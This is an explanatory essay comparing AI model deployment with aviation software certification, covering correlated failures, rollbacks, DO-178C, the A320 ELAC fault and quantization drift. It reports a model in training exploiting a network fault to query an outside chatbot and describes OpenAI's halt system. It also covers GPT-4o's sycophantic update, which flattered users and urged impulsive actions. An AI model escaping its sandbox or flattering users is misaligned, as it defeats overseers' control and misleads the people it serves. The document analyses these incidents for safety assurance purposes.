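Identical copies make testing cheaper, but they also concentrate the damage when a test misses something. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 units, and each has a 1% chance of a serious defect, independently of the rest. The expected number of defective units is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so a fleet like this usually has somewhere between 4 and 16 bad units.

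Now suppose that 1,000 copies of a model share a single 1% chance of having the defect. The expected number of defective copies is still 10, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

| | 1,000 units, independent defects | 1,000 copies, one shared chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number defective | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
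| Chance that none is defective | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all are defective | practically zero | 1% |

Shared risk has an advantage, since the whole fleet is free of the defect 99 times out of 100. But when the defect does occur, all 1,000 copies have it and the operator has no working ones left, whereas an operator with ten bad units can take them out of service and keep using the other 990. If many failures at once do more harm than the same failures would separately, as they would in hospitals or power grids, the independent fleet is safer.

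Even a little similarity has a large effect. If the defects in any two units have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

With 1,000 units and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 32.

Copies that share a defect fail only when they meet an input that triggers it, so they may fail at different times. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS logic, but the trigger was a false sensor reading, and the two crashes came more than four months apart. A model's failures will be similarly scattered if the triggers are odd requests from unconnected people, but they will cluster if thousands of people send the same kind of request, perhaps after a news event or because a jailbreak has spread online.

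### A backup with the same software

Engineers often protect a critical system by installing a spare. If each of two units fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, both fail on one flight in a million. But if the units have the same fault and receive the same input, the second adds almost no protection.

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed this way on its first flight, on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency press release, reports that both *inertial reference systems*, which measured the rocket's motion and orientation, had failed simultaneously. One was active, and the other was a running backup with identical hardware and software.

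The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the fault to software carried over from the Ariane 4. One step converted a 64-bit number, related to the rocket's horizontal speed, into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than the Ariane 4, so the number did not fit. The unit running the software then shut itself down, as it was designed to do after such an error. The calculation that caused the error had no use after lift-off.

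The backup failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, which left the flight computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over.

Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if random damage caused the error, because the spare is probably healthy. The board criticised the Ariane 5 programme for concentrating on random failures and giving too little thought to design errors. The board concluded that specification and design errors caused the loss of guidance information, and that the programme's reviews and tests had not adequately covered the inertial reference system (quoted in ESA, 1996). As with MCAS, a conformity check would have found nothing wrong.

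A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work has a similar problem. The software that runs the model usually samples tokens at random, so running the model several times and taking the most common answer can remove some chance errors, but not a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

### Different models that make similar mistakes

Using a checker from another company helps, but recent measurements suggest that it helps less than a buyer might expect from the different brand names.

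*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing developers, on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. When the researchers excluded questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data, the average on the remaining 414 was 0.78. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

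If all the forecasters' errors are about equally large, averaging *n* forecasts reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

Some of the correlation is probably bad luck that all forecasters share. If three forecasters give an event a 10% chance and it happens, their errors match even if none of them reasoned badly. The human figure also comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

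*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This measure excludes agreement that arises only because both models are usually right. On one public leaderboard, the models agreed in 60% of these cases. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed in 33%.

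Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which is a problem because a developer would want an accurate model as a checker. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose the same plausible wrong answers. Whatever the reason for the shared error, a check fails if both models give the same wrong answer.

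A second model is still useful because it exposes many of the errors that only one model makes, as well as the joint errors in which the two give different wrong answers. But a regulator should not multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail. If each model misses one dangerous request in 100, both would miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about one in 200 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

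### Orders that cover a whole design

Aviation law already addresses shared defects through airworthiness directives. Under section 39.5 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002), the FAA issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that others built to the same type design probably have it or will develop it. According to a draft FAA manual, nobody may then operate a covered product except as the directive requires. A directive may require an inspection, a repair or a new operating limit, or ground the aircraft.

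Deciding whether other aircraft are likely to have the same defect can take careful investigation. A crack in one wing might come from a hard landing, a bad batch of metal or a weak design, and a hard landing is no reason to suspect other aircraft. A defect in one unit can still justify a directive if the same factory could have repeated it. After the door plug blowout, the FAA grounded other 737-9s with such plugs until their operators had inspected them.

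For an AI model, this finding is almost automatic once investigators have traced a fault to the weights, but they would first have to rule out the configuration as the cause. If one airline's badly written system prompt caused the fault, other operators may have nothing to fix.

It is harder to say when an AI model has an unsafe condition. Every model gives some bad answers, and a service whose failure rate stays within the limit from a million clean test runs could still fail 3,000 times a day. A regulator would probably have to decide in advance how often a failure of a given severity may occur. Without such a threshold, the regulator could issue an order against a sound model because of one alarming conversation, and a developer could dismiss early signs of a real defect as expected errors.

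### Grounding a fleet and rolling back a model

American regulators grounded the 737 MAX from March 2019 until November 2020. Boeing had no earlier version of the MAX's flight-control software that it could safely reinstall, so airlines had to wait for the rewritten one. A company that runs a model on its own servers usually still has the previous version on disk, so it can replace the faulty version everywhere without visiting customers.

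OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful statements.

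OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. More runs of the same tests would hardly have helped, because none of them counted flattery as a failure. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up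 and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Five days from release to rollback is extremely fast by aviation's standards, but the defect also spread extremely fast. OpenAI finished the release in about a day, whereas a new aircraft design enters service only as quickly as a factory can build the aircraft. A staged release would limit the exposure. If a new version first handles 1% of a billion daily requests, it gets ten million runs in a day while the old version handles the rest. Those runs use real inputs, which removes one weakness of a laboratory test, but someone still has to know what a failure looks like.

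A rollback works only if an earlier version does not have the defect. If every earlier version has it too, the company must restrict the service or switch it off until the defect is fixed, which is much closer to grounding aircraft. A company also cannot roll back copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

Sometimes a developer must respond in less than a day. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job. OpenAI has since built a central halt system, one of the safeguards it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

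OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs permission to keep running the model, and after a stop order the serving software refuses the job's next request. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the delay to the software briefly storing earlier permissions. The system covers OpenAI's research jobs, while the company's public services run on a separate, more centralised setup with its own way of taking a model down.

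A model can stop in the middle of a sentence, whereas an airliner has to land before anyone can ground it. But stopping a model partway through a task can still cause harm. If an airline's assistant stops after cancelling a passenger's Friday flight but before booking the Saturday one, the passenger has no seat. OpenAI's system also refuses all requests from the jobs it covers if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is a sensible default for research, where an interrupted experiment seldom hurts anyone. But in a public service that hospitals and airlines rely on, a fault in the halt system could take every copy out of service at once.

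## How does aviation approve software, which it already copies perfectly?

Technicians can copy an airliner's software exactly from one aircraft to another, so aviation regulators had to answer the collapse argument long before anyone applied it to AI. They accepted most of it, and put nearly all their effort into how a company develops its software, but they still require a few checks for each installation. Those checks cover the computer as well as the program, and a fault in the Airbus A320 family in November 2025 showed why the computer needs checking too.

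### Approving the code through its development

The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent standard as ED-12C. Companies normally use DO-178C, but they don't have to. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as one acceptable way to meet the regulations, though a company that chooses this way must follow it in every applicable respect.

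Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. They then assign it a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

Engineers then turn the requirements for a system into requirements for its software, the software requirements into a design, and the design into source code that people can read. A compiler translates the source code into *executable object code*, the file that the aircraft's computer runs. DO-178C sets objectives for these steps, and the developer has to show that it met each one that applies at the software's level. If nobody checks the output of a tool that generates part of the software, the tool needs its own approval.

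FAA staff can't read everything, so they take samples. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a reviewer might trace one system requirement through the design and the code to the tests and their results. Reviewers may also look at how much of the code's structure the tests exercised, and at the developer's records of quality checks and changes. How closely they look depends partly on the company. The guidelines include optional worksheets that score a developer's experience, its past software problems and the novelty of the design. For Level A software, a low score points to high FAA involvement and a high score to medium involvement. For Level D, involvement is low whatever the score.

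The FDA applies the same reasoning to software in medical devices. But development assurance mainly shows that the code meets its requirements. If the requirements are wrong, a team can do every step properly and still deliver a dangerous program, which is largely what happened with MCAS.

DO-178C also bears on whether an AI model's weights are its design. The FAA counts at least six things as part of software's type design: the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable object code, an index that identifies the configuration, and a summary of what the developer did. The executable file is therefore part of the approved design, and an inspector can compare any copy with it, which supports treating a file of weights the same way. However, the regulator also holds the readable material that explains the executable. The FAA leaves the design description and source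 code out of the type design only at Level D, where a failure would have minor consequences. A file of weights has no readable source behind it, so its closest equivalent in conventional avionics is probably Level D software.

### What is left to check at installation

Before a company runs an official test to show that its product meets the regulations, an inspector must confirm that the software being tested is the software described in the approved documents. The FAA divides this check into two parts.

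In the *part conformity inspection*, which covers the piece of equipment, the inspector verifies that the company took the right files from its controlled library, followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and can read the expected part and version numbers from the equipment afterwards. In the *installation conformity inspection*, which covers the aircraft, the inspector verifies that the correct version is in the correct computer, which has its own part and serial numbers, and that the software starts up properly. If the versions don't match or the load fails, the loading procedure should produce an error message.

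An inspector can do the second job by watching a technician load the software and compare check values, usually CRCs, which also protect network traffic. The inspector can instead read the manufacturer's records, which should identify the aircraft, the computer and the software, and show when and how the software was loaded.

Nobody looks at the program's logic at this stage. The inspection can catch an outdated version, an incomplete load or the wrong type of computer, and little else. For an AI model, a hash and a good release record would catch roughly the same mistakes, except for the wrong type of computer, because a hash identifies only the file and not the machine that runs it.

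After certification, factories and airlines rely on similar checks. Many aircraft use *field-loadable software*, which technicians can replace without removing the computer. For this software, the FAA asks for protection against corruption and partial loading, a way to verify the part number after loading, and a safeguard against accidentally starting a load in flight. An earlier FAA order applied the collapse argument in a chapter on approving such software by "finding identicality", in which a maker of replacement parts showed that its software was the same as software the agency had already approved.

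### Settings that differ from one aircraft to the next

Avionics software often reads a separate file of settings. DO-178C calls this file a *parameter data item*, meaning data that influences how a program behaves without changing the program. Two aircraft can run bit-identical code but behave differently because their parameter files differ.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, publishes informational papers that aren't binding. Its *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives several examples from industry, including an engine control computer that measures outside air pressure to work out how much fuel the engine needs. The software is Level A because an error in the sensor can make the engine flame out. Each pressure sensor needs its own calibration, so the factory tests it at various temperatures and pressures and loads a table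 of corrections for that sensor into the computer's memory.

There could be hundreds or thousands of different tables, and most of them don't exist when the regulator approves the software. So the regulator approves the limits that the software requirements set on a table's size and the range of values it may hold. The developer tests the program with one or a few sample tables. Later, the factory makes a table for each unit, checks it in the unit's acceptance test and keeps it with the production records. FAS describes the values as manufacturing data, not design data.

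This is an exception to the view that software leaves nothing to inspect in each unit. Every engine control has the same program, but the table varies, and a wrong table could stop an engine. FAS's second example is a flight-control system's data on how the control surfaces are rigged on one particular aircraft. The software normally rejects values outside the valid range, but a wrong value inside the range could still affect safety, so somebody has to verify the file for that aircraft.

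DO-178C, as quoted in FAS (2024), requires checking that a parameter file is correct and complete and contains nothing the requirements do not define. When a manufacturer fills in the file after certification, the developer's approved plans must describe how to meet these objectives in the factory. When the developer fills it in before certification, as with the list of messages that computers exchange over a data link, a later change requires new analysis, verification and certification.

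Like a parameter file, an AI model's weights are numbers that a fixed program reads. But checking a parameter file depends on requirements that give each value a meaning or a range, and nobody can write those for a billion weights.

Airlines may themselves change a narrow category of items called *user-modifiable software*. According to FAS, data qualifies only if it has no adverse effect on safety, the aircraft's capabilities, the crew's workload, the parts of the software that users may not modify, or the mechanisms that protect those parts. The file's size and how easily an airline could edit it don't matter.

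An AI operator's system prompt fits neither category well. Operators edit prompts freely, like user-modifiable software, but a bad prompt can affect safety, and a program can't check ordinary sentences against a valid range.

### The A320 in November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising near Tampa, Florida, when its nose dropped without any command. The event lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, France's accident investigation agency. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that 22 people were injured.

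The A320 family has two *elevator aileron computers* (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The BEA notice adds that the drop probably happened during a switchover involving these computers. Four weeks later, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines that one model of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. The fault lay in the combination of software and hardware, since earlier software on ELAC B was not affected, and neither was any software on another model, ELAC E.

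*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how new software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation. A high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Airliners generally have memory that corrects such errors, but this does not protect the processor's own registers and cache. Designers therefore have several channels do the same calculation and take a vote, and the software can add its own protection. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle damaged one copy, the program could detect the damage and restore the value from another.

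Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough protection of this kind. He says this is a guess, and the NTSB was still investigating when he wrote in May 2026. The official directive describes a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor".

If Airbus's account is right, an inspector who compared the JetBlue aircraft's software with the approved file before the flight would have found a perfect match. The corruption was a fault in one unit and may have lasted only moments. It could move the aircraft because of a design defect, which was present wherever that software ran on that type of computer. Content is all there is to check in a stored file of weights, but a running copy also depends on the condition of the machine, and chips in data centres can corrupt calculations too.

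The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees the A320's design, issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) on November 28, the same day as Airbus's alert. The agency warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The directive covered every A319, A320 and A321 of the listed models and divided them into two groups. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers on Group 1 aircraft before the next flight after 23:59 UTC on November 29, but they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. For Group 2 aircraft, the directive only prohibited changes that would move them into Group 1.

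Whether an aircraft was in Group 1 depended on its engines and other features as well as its computer and software. According to the first version of Airbus's list, aircraft with the newer engine option were in the group if they had L104. Aircraft with the older engines also had to have either upturned wingtips, which Airbus calls sharklets, or a particular setting for a function that reduces loads on the structure. An A320 with the older engines and neither feature was outside the group, even if it had the same computer and a bit-identical program. Airbus gives no reason for this, but EASA was concerned about structural strength, so the likely reason is that the same unwanted movement would be more dangerous on some airframes than on others.

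The remedy was to go back to the previous software, L103+, but the way to do this depended on the hardware.

| Computer and aircraft | What the airline had to do |
|---|---|
| Loadable computer, in an aircraft that can load software | Upload L103+ to both computers, one after the other |
| Loadable computer, in an aircraft that cannot load software | Replace both computers with units that have L103+ |
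| Computer that cannot accept a software load | Replace both computers with units that have L103+ |

For an upload, the technician reads the part number from each computer, loads the old software, and reads the number again to check that L103+ is in place. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft.

ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* put the number of aircraft needing changes at about 6,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) gives firmer figures for the United States, where the order covered 2,007 aircraft but only about 550 were in Group 1. The labour cost $255 per aircraft, and the FAA had no figure for parts. Without good records, airlines could have had to hold all 2,007 on the ground while they found out which ones needed work.

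Airbus had a safe earlier version to go back to, which Boeing did not have with the 737 MAX, and many airlines could install it between flights. An AI company that restores an older model is doing something similar, but it can rarely say that a fault matters only on certain machines, because few people outside the company know which machines run the model.

EASA clarified the definitions in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July and identifies the affected equipment by two part numbers. Both numbers cover computers running L104 software, but one is for the computer that can be loaded with new software and the other is for the computer that cannot. Each part number therefore identifies a combination of hardware and software, which is what the airline needs to know.

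In 2026, a production problem at a coatings firm triggered a quality alert for 500 A321neos, which belong to the same family, according to KSL's *Airbus probes A321neo flaw as repair plan eases disruption*. To find aircraft with a fault like that, a manufacturer has to trace the supplier's work, because comparing software versions would not help.

### From a trained model to an aircraft's computer

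DO-178C depends on tracing each requirement down to the code, and machine learning prevents this. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explained that a designer cannot derive the details of a trained model from higher-level requirements. A neural network may have thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and no reviewer can trace one of them to something the aircraft is supposed to do. The agency concluded that its existing guidance for software and complex hardware was inadequate for such systems.

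A joint group of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill the gap. It was unpublished in September 2025, and a glossary from the aviation news service The Air Current lists it as still in development. The first version will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service and that were trained on examples with correct answers. The draft is also limited to functions whose failure would have major or minor consequences, which excludes the two most dangerous classes. A general-purpose AI assistant would probably fall outside the standard, since much of its training does not use examples with correct answers.

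The draft process has three stages. Developers first train a model and verify it in ordinary machine-learning software. They then write a *model description*, which defines each mathematical operation and how the operations fit together, but omits the parts that matter only in training. Finally, engineers implement the description on the aircraft's computer. The result, the *target model*, includes the hardware, the supporting software and their settings as well as the model.

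The middle stage exists because the usual tools for running models may slightly alter the calculation that the developer verified. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023), these tools are designed for easy and fast deployment. A tool may rearrange a calculation to save time, for example. The draft standard therefore requires *semantics preservation*, meaning that the model must keep its meaning when it moves to the new machine. If engineers can demonstrate this, they need not repeat all the original verification on the aircraft's computer.

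How close the match must be is open to interpretation. Researchers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA compare two answers in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025).

*Exact replication* means that the target model gives the same output as the trained model for every input, down to the last bit. Engineers have to reproduce the number format, the order of every addition and multiplication, the approximations used for functions such as exponentials, and the places where the processor holds intermediate results, because each of these can change how a number is rounded. Valot and colleagues report that an attempt at exact replication for a collision-avoidance model took a lot of work. Engineers could reverse-engineer the training software, but the work would apply to only one version, and developers update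 such software regularly.

*Approximate replication* allows the outputs to differ by a small margin, provided that the target model still meets every requirement the trained model met. The engineers have to work out the margin. Take the largest error on any test input. If *f* is the true value, *f₁* the trained model's output and *f₂* the target model's output, then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

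If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the target model can differ from the trained model by up to 0.45 on any input and still meet the requirement. If the trained model barely passes, there is almost no margin, and the engineers have to replicate it close to exactly.

### A helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried this on a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 measurements taken at each of 16 moments. They checked the trained model against the true values for 4,288 samples, using eight measures of error, and then calculated how far an implementation could deviate on each.

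The tightest limit came from R², which measures how much of the variation in the true values a model accounts for. The model scored 0.841 and needed at least 0.83. The researchers calculated that the score might fall below that minimum if the outputs shifted by more than 0.008. They then ran the model in several number formats and recorded the largest shift.

| Number format | Processor | Largest shift | Within 0.008? |
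|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | No |

The embedded processor, a type suited to vehicles and aircraft, did not reproduce the trained model exactly, but its largest shift was more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. File size alone does not determine whether a model passes. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number, but FP16 passed and BF16 failed because BF16 keeps fewer digits of precision.

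The limit of 0.008 may be too generous. The formula uses the model's average error, in which errors above and below the true value partly cancel. That works if the new machine shifts every output by about the same amount. In the worst case, each shift would add to the error the output already had, and the formula should then use the average size of the errors, which is about three times as large. With the published figures, the limit would fall to roughly 0.003. FP16 would be borderline, while the version on the embedded processor would still pass easily.

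The test also covered only those 4,288 samples, so another input could still produce a larger shift. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could mathematically prove a limit on the shift.

The code generators could not use the exported description of the model without changes, and none that the team considered supported the main type of operation in the weight estimator. The engineers therefore rebuilt the model by hand in a design tool for safety-critical software. Each of these steps could introduce a mistake even if every model weight were copied exactly, and a company that adapts someone else's AI model to its own hardware may face similar steps.

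The method is attractive in practice for AI in general because, once the developer sets the margin, whoever implements the model only has to compare its outputs with reference outputs and does not need to know the true answers. But this requires a number to compare and a requirement to compare it with. A weight estimate that is off by 0.003 is slightly wrong, whereas a chatbot's reply has no such scale, and a small shift in one token's score can change the rest of the reply.

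### Learned AI and learning AI

The whole draft standard assumes that the model stays the same after approval. The main distinction in the FAA's roadmap is between *learned AI*, which stays fixed in use because developers finish training it beforehand, and *learning AI*, which keeps changing as it operates.

Learned AI fits the existing system fairly well. The designer shows that one version is safe, the regulator accepts it, and the normal monitoring of aircraft in service then covers it. The designer may train an improved version on data from flights, but each new version must go through safety assurance before anyone installs it. The roadmap acknowledges that this limits how often a company can update, and it calls for methods that match the assurance effort to the size of the revision.

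For AI that keeps learning in service, the FAA says it is "not possible to qualify each version". Two aircraft that left the factory with identical software would each end up with a different version as they met different weather and traffic. The regulator would have to approve the learning process instead, including the safeguards against learning something false or dangerous. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring of their performance or *recurrent certification*, meaning a fresh approval at intervals.

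Most commercial AI models count as learned AI under this definition, but aviation has no experience of approving a new version every few weeks.

The whole service may be harder to classify than the model. Suppose an airline's assistant saves notes on how it resolved each complaint, and its scaffolding adds the relevant notes to later requests. The weights stay fixed, and every hash check succeeds. But after six months the assistant may handle the same complaint differently, and two airlines that began with the same product may now have different ones. The roadmap distinguishes algorithms under the designer's direct control from those that adapt in operation. How this assistant is classified depends on whether the regulator looks at the weights alone or at the weights and the notes together.

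## Is a quantized model still the approved design?

Many services run a model that the hosting company has quantized, meaning it has rounded the developer's weights to fewer bits, which saves a lot of memory. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, takes up about 594 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, while its 8-bit predecessor took just over a terabyte (Artificial Analysis, 2025). If a regulator approved the original, someone has to decide whether the quantized version is the same design, a modified one or a new one.

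### Rounding four weights

Quantization software usually works on small groups of weights, often 64 or 128 at a time. Take a group of just four: 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and 0.47. Of the 16 values that 4 bits allow, a simple scheme uses 15, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software first chooses a *scale*, the size of one step, so that the largest weight lands exactly on 7:

s = 0.82 / 7 ≈ 0.117

The quantizer divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. When the model runs, the serving stack multiplies the stored number by the same scale.

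| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.82 |
| −0.31 | −2.65 | −3 | −0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.47 | 4.01 | 4 | 0.47 |

A model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give 1.03 and the weights recovered from the stored numbers give about 0.94, an error of 9%. With 8 bits, the stored numbers can run from −127 to 127, and the same sum is 1.033.

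One unusually large weight can ruin the precision of its whole group. If the first weight were 8.2, the scale would be about 1.17 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Smaller groups limit this damage but take more space, because each group stores its own scale. Formats called "4-bit" therefore differ in size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared formats that averaged between 4.25 and 5 bits per weight. The simplest quantization method rounds every weight to the nearest step, while two popular ones, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors would do the most harm.

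### Weights, activations and the attention cache

A company can also round numbers that aren't weights. *Activations* are the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next, and they differ with every request. The *attention cache* stores results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache can take up a lot of memory in a long conversation, which gives companies a reason to compress it.

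Quantization changes the weight file only when it is applied to the weights. A provider that rounds activations or the attention cache can start from a bit-identical copy of the approved weights, which will pass every hash and signature check. The rounding is then part of the configuration, so an inspector who looks only at the file will miss it.

### When the low-precision version is the original

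Most of the research on lost quality concerns rounding after training. Some developers instead use *quantization-aware training*, which rounds the weights during training so that they adapt to the coarser steps. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the lab did this in the later stages of training because ordinary quantization often causes substantial losses in models that reason at length. It reports all of the model's benchmark results at 4-bit precision. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar choice by OpenAI, which stored over 90% of those models' weights at 4.25 bits each during later training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for a newer model with 2.8 trillion weights.

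Developers may be able to use low precision as early as pretraining. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a model with 12 billion weights in a 4-bit format on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss closely tracked that of an 8-bit reference, with a small gap late in training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes for this kind of training but cautions that its results may not hold for larger production runs.

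For a model like Kimi K3, the developer trained, tested and released the 4-bit version, so that version is the approved design rather than a degraded copy of it. A provider that ran it with 16-bit activations would depart from the design, even though its arithmetic would be more precise.

### The same score with different answers

When someone rounds the weights of a finished model, they usually check the result by running a benchmark on both versions and comparing accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and quantization turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays the same, even though 100 answers, or 10%, have switched between right and wrong.

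*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure and called the changes *flips*. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On a set of school maths problems, between 12% and 30% of answers flipped under some 8-bit and 4-bit schemes. These figures exclude answers that changed from one wrong option to another.

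Quantization corrects about as many answers as it spoils, which is surprising because random damage should break more right answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the lead that a model's first choice has over its second. In one test of Llama 2 70B, the average lead was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small errors overturn narrow leads, so wrong answers change more often than right ones. When they change, they become correct somewhat more than a third of the time, which is enough to roughly offset the right answers lost. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether two models are the same, and a list of the original model's known mistakes may be out of date for the quantized copy.

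A finer measure looks at each token. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the quantized copy gives 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, the total variation is (0.05 + 0.07 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.07. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measured the average total variation over many tokens for 802 altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was nearly equal to this average, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.07 would therefore mean that the most likely token changed at roughly 7% of positions. At 2 bits per weight, it changed at between 94% and 100% of them.

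Even a small chance of changing each token can make a long reply likely to change. If each token has an independent 2% chance of changing, a 128-token reply has only about an 8% chance (0.98^128) of staying the same.

A quantized model can word its replies differently without behaving differently. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models and compared their replies to harmful requests with the originals'. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies matched word for word, and between 3% and 10% of prompts produced a flip from compliance to refusal or the reverse. The overall rate of compliance did not change significantly for any of the three models. A regulator who counted every flip as a defect would reject nearly harmless copies, so the count needs a baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work that counts only the flips beyond those that a restart, a different serving program or a different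 grouping of requests would cause.

### Accuracy at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Most studies find that 8-bit versions lose almost no accuracy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits preserved accuracy, and rounding only the weights to 4 bits lowered it by about one point with the best methods. They classed 3 bits as risky. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on easy ones.

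*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods at each precision. The table gives average scores on six reasoning benchmarks for two of its models.

| Precision of the weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| 4 bits, best method | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| 4 bits, worst method | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| 3 bits, best method | 67.1 | 74.7 |
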